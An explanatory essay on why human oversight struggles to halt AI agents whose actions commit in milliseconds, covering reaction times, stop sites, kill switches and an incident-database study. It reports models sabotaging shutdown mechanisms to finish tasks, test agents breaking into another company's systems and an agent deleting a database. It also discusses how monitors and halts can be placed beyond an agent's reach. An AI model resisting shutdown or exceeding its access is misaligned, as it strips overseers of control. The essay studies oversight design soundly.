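# Limits of contractual and organisational controls on AI agents: delay, cost and reversibility when execution takes milliseconds

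## What are contractual and organisational controls, and how fast do AI agents act?

Contractual and organisational controls are how a firm governs those who act for it. They include employment contracts, spending limits, second signatures on large payments, supervision, audits and the threat of dismissal. Firms developed them for people and for suppliers staffed by people. Most take effect only when somebody reads, decides or objects.

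Firms now apply the same means to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as files, payment services and other programs, rather than only producing text. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds to its definition that agents work "with only limited human oversight". The paper opens with a case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and ended the month at a loss, partly because it kept selling metal cubes below cost. The losses built up over weeks and checking the books would probably have revealed them, so nobody had to stop the agent within a second. Other mistakes take effect at once, and a control that works at human speed may come too late to stop them.

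### One agent and its invoices

A firm might let an agent check incoming invoices and pay the correct ones. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent looks up the purchase order, compares the amounts, checks the supplier's bank details and then sends the money. Each step is a tool call, a single request by the agent to an outside program. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting language models to such programs, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. The calls to look up an order and to send €48,000 are similar in form, since both are short pieces of text with the name of a tool and a few arguments.

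The difference lies in the commit point, the moment when an action takes effect and can no longer simply be cancelled. A lookup effectively has no commit point, while the payment's depends on the bank. If the bank collects transfers for an evening run, the order may remain cancellable for hours, but an instant transfer may be final within seconds. The same mistake by the same agent can therefore be easy or very hard to correct, depending on a payment setting that the finance department may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

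### Controls before, during and after the action

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, sorts the classic tools of agency law and economics by when they apply. Incentives work mainly before the principal hands over a task, monitoring works during the task, and enforcement comes afterwards. A firm's everyday controls fit the same order, with approval rules and written authority alongside incentives in the first group.

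| When it acts | Control | Kind | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Approval limit | Organisational | Payments above €5,000 wait for a named manager |
| Before | Separation of duties | Organisational | Whoever adds a supplier cannot also pay that supplier |
| Before | Written authority | Organisational inside the firm, contractual towards a bank or vendor | A mandate lists the accounts and suppliers that the agent may pay |
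| During | Supervision | Organisational | A clerk watches the outgoing payments |
| During | Halt | Organisational as an order, technical as a switch | Further payments stop; earlier ones stand |
| After | Audit | Organisational, sometimes contractual | An auditor compares payments with deliveries |
| After | Liability | Contractual or statutory | The firm claims its loss from the software vendor |
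| After | Dismissal or termination | Contractual | The firm ends the vendor's contract and withdraws the agent's access |

A contractual control binds the parties to an agreement, and if one breaks it, the other can bring a claim. An organisational control works through roles and internal rules. A technical control is a program or device that enforces a limit even when nobody is watching. The same limit can take all three forms. For example, a €5,000 payment ceiling may be a clause in the vendor's contract, a line in the finance manual or a setting in the payment service. Only the setting would block a €48,000 payment at three in the morning.

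Another weakness of contractual controls is that a firm can contract with the vendor, the bank or the employee who set the agent up, but not with the agent itself. This is because, as Kolt points out, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, recognises only individuals, organisations and governments as principals or agents. Bonuses and penalties also do not work on a system that is not motivated by money. Kolt adds that incentives often target disloyalty, the usual way human agents cause harm, whereas AI agents tend to cause harm through incompetence. Liability is still useful because it gives the vendor a reason to build a better product, but it does not help with a payment already under way.

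Lawmakers have turned to controls that act during the task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that oversight may need three forms: review afterwards, intervention in real time and continuous monitoring of the system. It also reports the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a simple test to guard against this. If an organisation claims human oversight of an action, a person should be able to intervene at some point in the action before the relevant consequence. Oversight by a clerk who sees payments only after they are completed would fail this test.

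### Seconds of deliberation, milliseconds of commit

Agents built on language models are slow compared with ordinary software. They run in a loop in which the model reads everything that has happened so far, generates some reasoning and writes a tool call, and the outside program responds. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for this kind of work, estimates that a turn of a thousand tokens (word fragments) on a small model takes two to three seconds, and that a case of fifteen turns takes half a minute, not counting delays from the tools.

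Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, timed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents, some on Amazon's platform for agents and some on a self-hosted server. The median wait for the model was 2.7 seconds, and nine in ten waits fell between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Each extra token in the answer added about 19 milliseconds to the wait, but a longer conversation added no measurable delay. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, where they ran two mid-sized models on five sets of test tasks. The models took up 71 to 98 per cent of the running time, and the tools took up the rest.

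Sreenivasa measured a median of 0.97 seconds for 30 tool calls to two public web services. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median of 1.19 seconds on a web-browsing test, where the slowest 5% of calls took 70 seconds or more. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) also found that tool times varied by several orders of magnitude. These figures cover the whole round trip, and the commit, when a change becomes final, is only one part of it. When an agent asks a database to change a record, the database typically commits a small change in a few milliseconds, and the network and the reply take up the rest of the time. None of these studies timed the commit. Sreenivasa's figure of 5 to 40 milliseconds per step is the estimated computing time of the software around the model, not the commit time.

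"Milliseconds" thus applies to the commit, not the whole task. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which an agent investigates a business account for 175 seconds on average, mostly waiting for one tool after another. A separate stage of rules and statistics then decides in 21 milliseconds whether the account is compromised. Except for a subset of managed accounts, no person reviews that decision before the system enforces it.

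Supervisors can use only part of the time the model spends on its slow deliberation. *Exstill* describes a loop in which an outsider sees nothing of a turn until it is complete, because no program can run a call whose arguments do not yet exist. In the invoice case, the wrong account number may first appear in the last few tokens of a three-second turn. Some products display the model's reasoning as it appears, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes such traces as dense, long and too fast to review easily.

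Two findings by Yuan and colleagues make this worse. A single model reply can contain several tool calls, so one reply might send ten payments. Calls that change things also tend to come late. On two of the five test sets, reading and searching made up roughly 60 to 80 per cent of calls in the first quarter of the run in several set-ups, and almost none in the last quarter, when editing and executing had replaced them. The classification is crude, since it counts every shell command as execution, even one that only lists files. The shift was also much weaker on a set of general research tasks. Still, a supervisor who judges a run harmless from its start may have seen few of the calls that change things.

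When a person reviews an agent's work, the wait can easily be longer than the review itself. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code submitted by agents, found a median of 3.9 hours between submission and review in the reviewers' early period and 13.5 hours in their later one. The paper's possible explanations include a growing backlog and a lower priority for routine submissions, so neither figure measures how long the inspection itself took. For handovers from an agent to a person, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sensibly proposes separate measures of the time until someone acknowledges the alert, the time until that person has competent control, and what the agent does in between.

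| Event | Usual duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange's computer matches two orders | Microseconds to about a millisecond | Common estimate |
| Fixed rules decide on an account | 21 milliseconds | *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* |
| A person presses a button at an expected signal | About a quarter of a second | Common estimate |
| A call to a web service, there and back | About 1 second, sometimes over a minute | Sreenivasa; *SPORK* |
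| One model reply | 2.7 seconds | Sreenivasa |
| A person reads a 200-word approval request | About 50 seconds | Arithmetic, at 240 words a minute |
| A reviewer gets round to an agent's code | 3.9 to 13.5 hours | *Habituation at the Gate* |
| A question goes up to a manager and back | Minutes to a working day | Common estimate |
| A court gives judgment | Months to years | Common estimate |

Someone waiting for a light to come on can react in a quarter of a second, which is less time than a typical web call takes. A clerk would need longer to catch a payment going to the wrong account, because it looks just like a correct payment until somebody compares the account numbers.

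### Stronger oversight or technical limits

Whether human oversight can keep up with such agents is disputed. Protocol Institute's *Constitutional software*, a reference work for practitioners, argues that once agents act faster than people can decide, more monitoring does not restore control. Instead, people must define the permitted actions in advance and build them into constraints that run at machine speed. *Constitutional software* tests each constraint by asking whether a fully compromised agent could still do the dangerous thing. An instruction to the invoice agent never to pay unfamiliar accounts fails this test because it depends on the model's compliance. A payment service that rejects every account outside an approved list passes, provided that the agent cannot edit the list.

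The security company CrowdStrike has documented lateral movement, the spread of an intrusion from one machine to the next, in 27 seconds. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) calls it "an architectural impossibility" for a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time. That seems right for a process that begins with somebody noticing, but the figure describes intrusions, not a firm's own agents at their ordinary work. The argument also does not apply to an approval gate, a rule that holds an action until a named person consents. The usual objection to gates is the delay they cause. Petr Svoboda, a software founder who sells his own platform, argues in TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences* that a firm which approves every action has rebuilt the queue that automation was meant to remove. He proposes that people decide earlier, on whole classes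 of action.

Mitchell and colleagues come closest to the opposite view. They agree that current agent products erode the attention and skill that oversight depends on, but argue that better design and working routines can support both. They propose explicit verification before a consequential step, batch review of related actions, planted errors to test whether reviewers still catch them, enforced breaks, and reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. Their position paper gives stronger evidence that oversight decays than that these remedies work for agents. Many of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new. None requires a person to stop a payment while it is being processed, and the proposals also include automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval.

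The camps overlap more than their titles suggest. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same idea in several recent classifications, which is that people exercise control before and after an agent acts, not during the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that if an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". Even this is not yet settled practice. The Model Context Protocol only recommends ("SHOULD") that a person be able to deny a tool call, whereas it requires ("MUST") certain data fields in every request.

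How much judgement a firm can write down beforehand is still disputed. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) considers a rule fit for automatic enforcement only if the event is observable before execution, the rule is definite enough, the firm can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. A transfer to an unknown account meets all four conditions. But an invoice from a familiar supplier can be correct in every field and still charge for advice the supplier never gave, and no rule about amounts or accounts will catch it. The Protocol Institute's report acknowledges a similar limit in its own spending ceilings, which cap the volume of payments but still allow a single wrong one. For such an invoice, the firm needs either someone who knows what the supplier delivered to check it before the commit point, or a way to get the money back.

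## Why can a person not interrupt an action that takes milliseconds?

A check helps only if it finishes within the intervention window, which is the time between the first sign that an action is wrong and its commit point. Suppose an agent sends a payment order with the wrong account number, and the instant transfer goes through 100 milliseconds later. If the error first appears in that order, the window is 100 milliseconds. The several minutes the agent may have spent on the invoice beforehand do not count, because there was no error to see yet.

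### Comparing the delay with the window

To stop the payment, a person has to notice the sign, understand what it means, decide what to do and press something. The order must then reach the program that carries out the payment. These steps follow one another, so their times add up:

human latency = detection + understanding + decision + actuation + propagation

Interruption works only if this sum is shorter than the intervention window. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) states the same requirement without reference to time. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that intervention is necessary and enough control over the system to intervene.

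If the latency is longer than the window, the action goes through, though a halt can still prevent later ones. The harm in the meantime is roughly:

harm before halt ≈ harmful actions per second × human latency in seconds × average loss per action

This estimate excludes any harm done before the first sign. It also assumes a steady stream of similar actions, so it understates the loss when an agent does most of its damage with one call, for example by deleting the most valuable database first.

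The times below, for a clerk who watches the invoice agent, are only illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The clerk notices a warning on the payments screen | 5 s | A clearer alarm |
| Understanding | The clerk opens the payment and compares the account number with the supplier's file | 20 s | A display with both numbers side by side |
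| Decision | The clerk chooses between stopping one supplier's payments and stopping all of them | 8 s | A rule agreed in advance |
| Actuation | The clerk finds and presses the stop control | 1 s | A button within reach |
| Propagation | The order travels to the payment service | 1 s | A direct link to that service |
| Total | | 35 s | |

A clerk who needs 35 seconds to halt an agent cannot stop a single payment that commits in 100 milliseconds, but can stop some of a long series. If the agent makes 600 payments to the same wrong account over one minute, it makes ten a second, so about 350 go through before the halt takes effect and the clerk prevents the other 250. At €80 each, the firm loses €28,000 and keeps €20,000. Trading firms have had the same problem on a larger scale, when faulty programs kept sending orders while staff looked for the cause.

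An agent that waits for a model reply before every call would not reach ten calls a second. Sreenivasa measured a median of 2.7 seconds per model reply, so reaching that rate would take 27 agents working in parallel, each making one call per reply. However, a single agent can write a short script that loops through 600 invoices and sends one payment after another without going back to the model.

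### How fast people react

The best measurements of these steps come from other fields. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand. A bull's-eye appeared on the left or right of a screen every 1 to 1.8 seconds, and participants pressed a mouse button as quickly as they could. Their average reaction time over 120 trials was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for delays in the monitor and mouse.

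Conditions were close to ideal, since the participants knew that a signal was coming within two seconds, had only one possible response, and had nothing to understand. They would still have missed a 100-millisecond window by a wide margin. The experimenters counted any press within 110 milliseconds of the bull's-eye as a false alarm. They estimated that perceiving the signal took 131 milliseconds, which leaves 80 to 100 milliseconds for moving the finger. Even if a person noticed the signal instantly, that movement alone would take up most or all of the window.

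Automated driving is a closer comparison because the driver may be doing something else when the car needs help. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined take-over time as the time from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In 2.72 seconds, about 27 of the 600 payments would go through.

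Almost all of these studies used driving simulators, and real roads may differ. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs at four vehicle manufacturers. That is still more than ten times the window for a single payment. They also warn against planning with averages, because take-over times have a long tail of slow responses and a car that allows only the average time gives many drivers too little.

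Take-over time also ends at the driver's first input, when the car may not yet be under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that drivers needed 3.12 seconds on average to press the take-over button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle, about seven seconds in all. The time to regain control varied far more than the time to press the button, from almost nothing to 21 seconds.

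Some cars on the road give drivers less time than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations where the automation could no longer keep the car in its lane. The warnings came 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left the lane. A participant in the New Zealand experiment could have pressed a button in that time, but few drivers could have looked up, understood the situation and steered.

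The clerk will usually need longer than a driver, who can see at a glance that the car is heading for an obstacle and has practised steering and braking for years. The driving figures are therefore better used as a lower limit on the clerk's reaction time than as an estimate of it.

### What alarms and displays can shorten

Alarms help people take over faster. Zhang and colleagues found that a take-over request cut the average time by 0.58 seconds compared with no request. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although this comparison rests on five or fewer studies. A second meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and reports that alerts reduced take-over time by 64.7 per cent. It attributes a further 14.8 per cent to head-up displays, which project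 information into the driver's view. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect for alerts, as 0.58 seconds is only about a fifth of the 2.72-second average.

An alarm mainly shortens detection, and a good display shortens understanding. If the clerk's alarm cut detection from five seconds to one, and a better screen cut understanding from 20 seconds to ten, the total would fall from 35 seconds to 21, and the clerk would save 390 payments instead of 250. But deciding, pressing the button and passing on the order would still take ten seconds, so 100 payments would be lost even if the clerk noticed and understood the mistake at once.

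Firms can also speed up the decision, for example by telling the clerk to stop everything whenever the alarm sounds. But the clerk then no longer judges anything, and a program could apply the same rule within milliseconds. Time pressure has a similar but smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency, but Liang and colleagues conclude that tight time limits also make people handle the take-over worse.

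Alarms also depend on somebody or something recognising the failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective but able to pass them. Participants readily caught the defects that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, even when they were highly confident in their judgement. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others misread the evidence. People may take days to detect a mistake like this, or may never detect it.

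### One supervisor and many agents

People can struggle to keep track of even one agent as it operates a computer screen. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants watched the agent closely, yet seven could not always tell whether it was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them. They had to follow the web page and the agent's written reasoning at the same time. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) described switching between similar panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

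In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people were still less likely to fall for a manipulative web design when they supervised an agent. They often did so by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This cautious strategy requires little understanding, but it leaves some tasks unfinished and would be harder to use with 20 agents at once.

A person supervising 20 agents runs short of attention before reaction speed becomes the problem. If the supervisor looks at each agent for three seconds, a full round takes one minute, so a warning sign that appears at a random moment goes unseen for about 30 seconds on average. An alarm that identifies the right agent can remove most of this delay, but only while one agent at a time needs help. If two agents go wrong together and each check takes 35 seconds, the supervisor halts the second after 70 seconds. By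 then, an agent that makes 600 calls in a minute has finished. Approval requests also pile up when they arrive faster than people can answer them.

In practice, supervisors rarely give an agent their full attention. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment admitted to scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. *The Law of Stop* (2026) also notes that vigilance decays when a process rarely demands action. The New Zealand participants saw a signal at least every two seconds, whereas an invoice agent might run for weeks without a serious error.

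### Stepping in before the harmful call

One objection is that agents often work for minutes or hours, so a supervisor could follow the plan and intervene from the first suspicious step, long before a payment order or other action becomes final. Agents do leave pauses. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes one that took 5.8 seconds to produce a single mouse click in a colour-matching game. The coloured squares moved in the meantime, so the click would have hit the wrong one, but a monitoring program detected this and discarded the click. Many firms also keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

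The objection is strongest when harm develops over several steps. An agent might search a customer database, read private emails, save the contents to a working file and then send that file to an outside address. Each step can look reasonable on its own, but together they leak private data. Someone following the whole sequence could intervene before the agent sends the file.

In *SafetyDrift* (2026), Dhodapkar and Pishori tested whether a program can predict such leaks. They recorded 357 runs of one agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They scored each step on the sensitivity of the data the agent had seen, the power of its tools and whether its actions were reversible. They then estimated how often runs moved between five risk levels. On 72 runs set aside for testing, their monitor caught 94.7 per cent of the violations, on average 3.7 steps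 before they occurred, and raised a false alarm on 11.8 per cent of the harmless runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 per cent of the violations.

At 2.7 seconds per model reply, a warning 3.7 steps ahead gives a human supervisor only about ten seconds, plus whatever time the tools take. That is long enough to press a button but too short for the clerk's 35-second check, and it is about as long as one agent took to delete a company's database. The warning is more useful if the monitor pauses the agent before calling a person, because the pause postpones the commit point and the person can then take as long as necessary. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest this as one possible response, and *The Law of Stop* likewise argues that the safest design is sometimes one in which the machine stops itself before it calls anyone.

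The type of task may also explain the results better than drift does. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and code debugging did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before its first step would have caught 97 per cent of all violations, with false alarms on 12 per cent of the harmless runs, which is almost exactly the monitor's performance. Most of the scoring was based only on which tool the agent used, so an email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed the private data. A firm could reasonably decide to restrict outgoing email for such tasks from the start instead of waiting for a warning.

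The objection fails when the harmful call has no earlier sign. Even in Dhodapkar and Pishori's own data, an agent at the second-lowest of five risk levels had a 13 per cent chance of moving to a violation in a single step. The invoice agent can look up the right purchase order, compare the right amounts and then put one wrong digit into the account number. A supervisor who had followed the run for ten minutes would have seen only good work before that error, and would still have only 100 milliseconds to intervene.

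### Stop switches and rollback

Gardhouse and colleagues make the broader legal argument that people cannot easily monitor and override agents that work at superhuman speed, particularly when several agents interact or start further agents. People's limited understanding of how agents reach decisions makes this harder. They also question two common remedies. A kill switch shuts a system down after certain events, but somebody must foresee and specify those events, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Rollback requires a clearly defined, safe earlier state to which the system can return, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

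Gardhouse and colleagues mainly criticise Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let the human overseer interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. The article assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible, which they call naive. They also find that the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to put into practice the oversight measures that the provider must design and explain. The deployer must, however, assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use when certain risks arise.

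The argument rests on legal analysis, not measurements, so the cautious wording that kill switches and rollbacks "might not be effective" is appropriate. Comparing the latency with the window shows more exactly where the argument applies. A stop button is still valuable for the 600 payments, although it can't stop the first one. The point about foreseeing events applies more to automatic switches than to people. A person can react to something nobody predicted but needs seconds or minutes, while an automatic switch can act within milliseconds but only on events that somebody has specified in advance, so neither will catch an unforeseen harmful call that commits at once.

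Even a halt that arrives in time to prevent some payments may not leave the system in what the Act calls a "safe state". When the clerk stops the run after 350 of 600 payments, no more money leaves the account. But the payment records may still list all 600 invoices as settled, and a careless restart could send the first 350 payments again. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the records should look like after a halt and who may restart the agent.

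## Who can halt a running agent, and how often does it happen in time?

A stop order has to reach a particular piece of software, and an agent consists of several. The invoice agent has a language model, which one company runs, and a program that passes the model's requests to other software. That program may run on servers the firm rents from a cloud company.

### Six places to stop an agent

*The Law of Stop*, an article by the law professor Oren Perez, lists six sites where somebody can halt such a system. Applied to the invoice agent, they look like this:

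| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The agent writes no further payment requests | Requests it has already written |
| Connections to tools and services | Deploying firm | The agent loses its usual route to the payment service | The program may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | Deploying firm or cloud company | The program sends nothing more | Orders the bank already holds, or a second copy of the program |
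| The model's servers | Model provider | The model stops answering | The program, including any script the model wrote earlier |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Nobody can run the model on them | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them, not running them |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | All equipment at that location stops | Payments already made; the power cut may also damage the logs |

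The script that looped through 600 invoices never went back to the model, so cutting off the model would not have slowed it. The firm would have had to shut down the script's server or withdraw the script's access to the payment service. Even then, any orders waiting at the bank for the evening run would have gone out unless the bank cancelled them. An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still working through earlier instructions.

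Perez does not claim that the list is complete. He adds the channel agents use to communicate, because the OpenAI test agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated through a shared software repository. A bank can also stop an agent's payments by refusing its orders, even if the firm's program keeps sending them.

Whoever halts the agent must also decide what happens to the step it is carrying out. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of 22 agent systems, lists three options: abort at once, finish the current step or roll back what the agent has done. It leaves open which is best, and the answer depends on the task. Suppose the invoice agent first sends the money and then marks the invoice as paid. If it aborts between the two calls, the invoice still looks open, and a restart may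 pay it again. Letting it finish costs at most one more wrong payment of €80 and leaves the records consistent. Rolling back would require the bank to return the money. For an agent that is deleting customer records one after another, aborting at once is usually better, because each further deletion adds to the damage.

According to *The Law of Stop*, standards for physical machinery also separate an immediate cut of power from a controlled wind-down. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or gas leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

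### Who may give the order, and on what evidence

Perez argues that stopping an agent requires four things, and a switch is only one of them. He calls the four technical affordances (what somebody can stop, where, how quickly and with what side effects), interruption authority (who may order the stop), epistemic triggers (what evidence justifies it) and epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts). In the invoice firm, the clerk might see the wrong account number and have the stop button on the screen, yet need the finance director's permission to use it. A supplier who phones to say no money has arrived may have the best evidence, but the firm may have no procedure for acting on the call.

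A stop can fail even when all four are in place. On 27 February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. The button was available in both accidents, but two cases are too few to show that the campaign worked.

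It is harder to decide who may stop an agent than who may stop an escalator. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT should press the button when AI is embedded in business software. Letting anyone press it is also a mistake. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a quick check on who is giving it.

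For its most severe monitoring alerts, OpenAI pauses the activity unless its responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, Gulf News reports. This default is sensible because the pause happens even if responders reach no conclusion. But if the activity continues while they check, a script making ten payments a second could send 18,000 in that half hour. In September 2026, OpenAI told members of Congress that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026).

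An agent may also resist being halted. *The Law of Stop* cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most models resist more often. Such experiments use contrived situations, and in a separate test with realistic, harmless scenarios the rate was only about 16 per cent. The results are still a good reason to place the halt outside the model. The program that carries out the model's requests is ordinary software, so a firm can withdraw its password or cut its connection whatever the model writes, provided the agent cannot restore that access.

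### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his classification and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He resolved their disagreements by fixed rules and judged hard cases himself. After he removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

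In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 | 2.6% |

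The 20 per cent with a stop includes stops that came too late to prevent harm, because the categories record what ended a deployment and not how soon. Examples are Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Both may have prevented further deaths, but neither interrupted the accidents that led to it. Only the 32 real-time cut-offs resemble what a firm would need to stop a payment that commits in milliseconds.

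Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the systems that kept running. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the authority to order it or the technology to carry it out was missing.

| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
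|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The upper four rows and the lower three sort the same 632 incidents in two ways. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is a typical case of missing authority. Its inaccuracy and racial bias were well documented, and switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. In contrast, a shopping-centre robot that ran into a small child lacked the technology to recognise the danger in time.

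The invoice agent belongs in both the economic-harm row of this table, where authority was usually missing, and the agentic row, where technology usually was. The agentic row offers little guidance on payment software, because 23 of its 30 technical gaps involve vehicles or robots and only six involve software agents. Six cases are too few to conclude that a firm's payment software lacks a usable switch.

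Stops were more common for autonomous systems. They occurred in 18 per cent of incidents with non-agentic systems, 23 per cent with systems that assist a human decision and 32 per cent with agentic systems. About two thirds of the agentic incidents therefore ended without a stop. The difference between the three groups remained when Perez took the type of harm into account. He leaves open whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or those machines are more dangerous.

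Missing authority or technology accounts for fewer than half of the agentic incidents that were not stopped. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 32 per cent ended in a stop, so 82 did not. Authority or technology was missing in 35 of those. In the other 47, a stop was available and nobody used it. Those firms and authorities needed somebody who noticed the danger, knew about the existing switch and was prepared to use it, rather than a new switch.

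### How far to trust the coding

The two models chose the same stop mechanism in 80 per cent of the retained incidents. Because most incidents had no stop, two coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 63 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46. The models agreed less often, in 60 per cent of incidents, on whether a stop would have been feasible, with a kappa of 0.32. The calculation about unused switches depends on this feasibility judgement and on the classification of autonomy, which Perez considers the least reliable of his descriptive labels.

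Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the answer for five. The error rate for the whole set is probably lower, because Perez deliberately chose difficult and serious incidents.

The finding that authority was missing more often than technology depends heavily on one coding rule. It treats harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the ground that victims mainly lack a remedy that works across borders. But nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, a limit noted in the same rules, so another researcher could classify many of these cases as technical. The share of incidents without a stop is more robust, rising from 80 to about 86 per cent if the disputed cases are resolved the other way.

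A bigger problem for estimating a failure rate is that the database collects publicly reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later, and over-represents conspicuous harms. A clerk who halts an agent after three wrong payments has little reason to tell anyone outside the firm. The database includes some successful stops as near harms, but the 80 per cent figure describes harms that became public and probably overstates how often firms fail to stop their own agents.

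### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Most act on a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a running system. Vietnam's law goes furthest in assigning responsibility. Developers and providers must suspend, recall or repair a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can order a suspension themselves.

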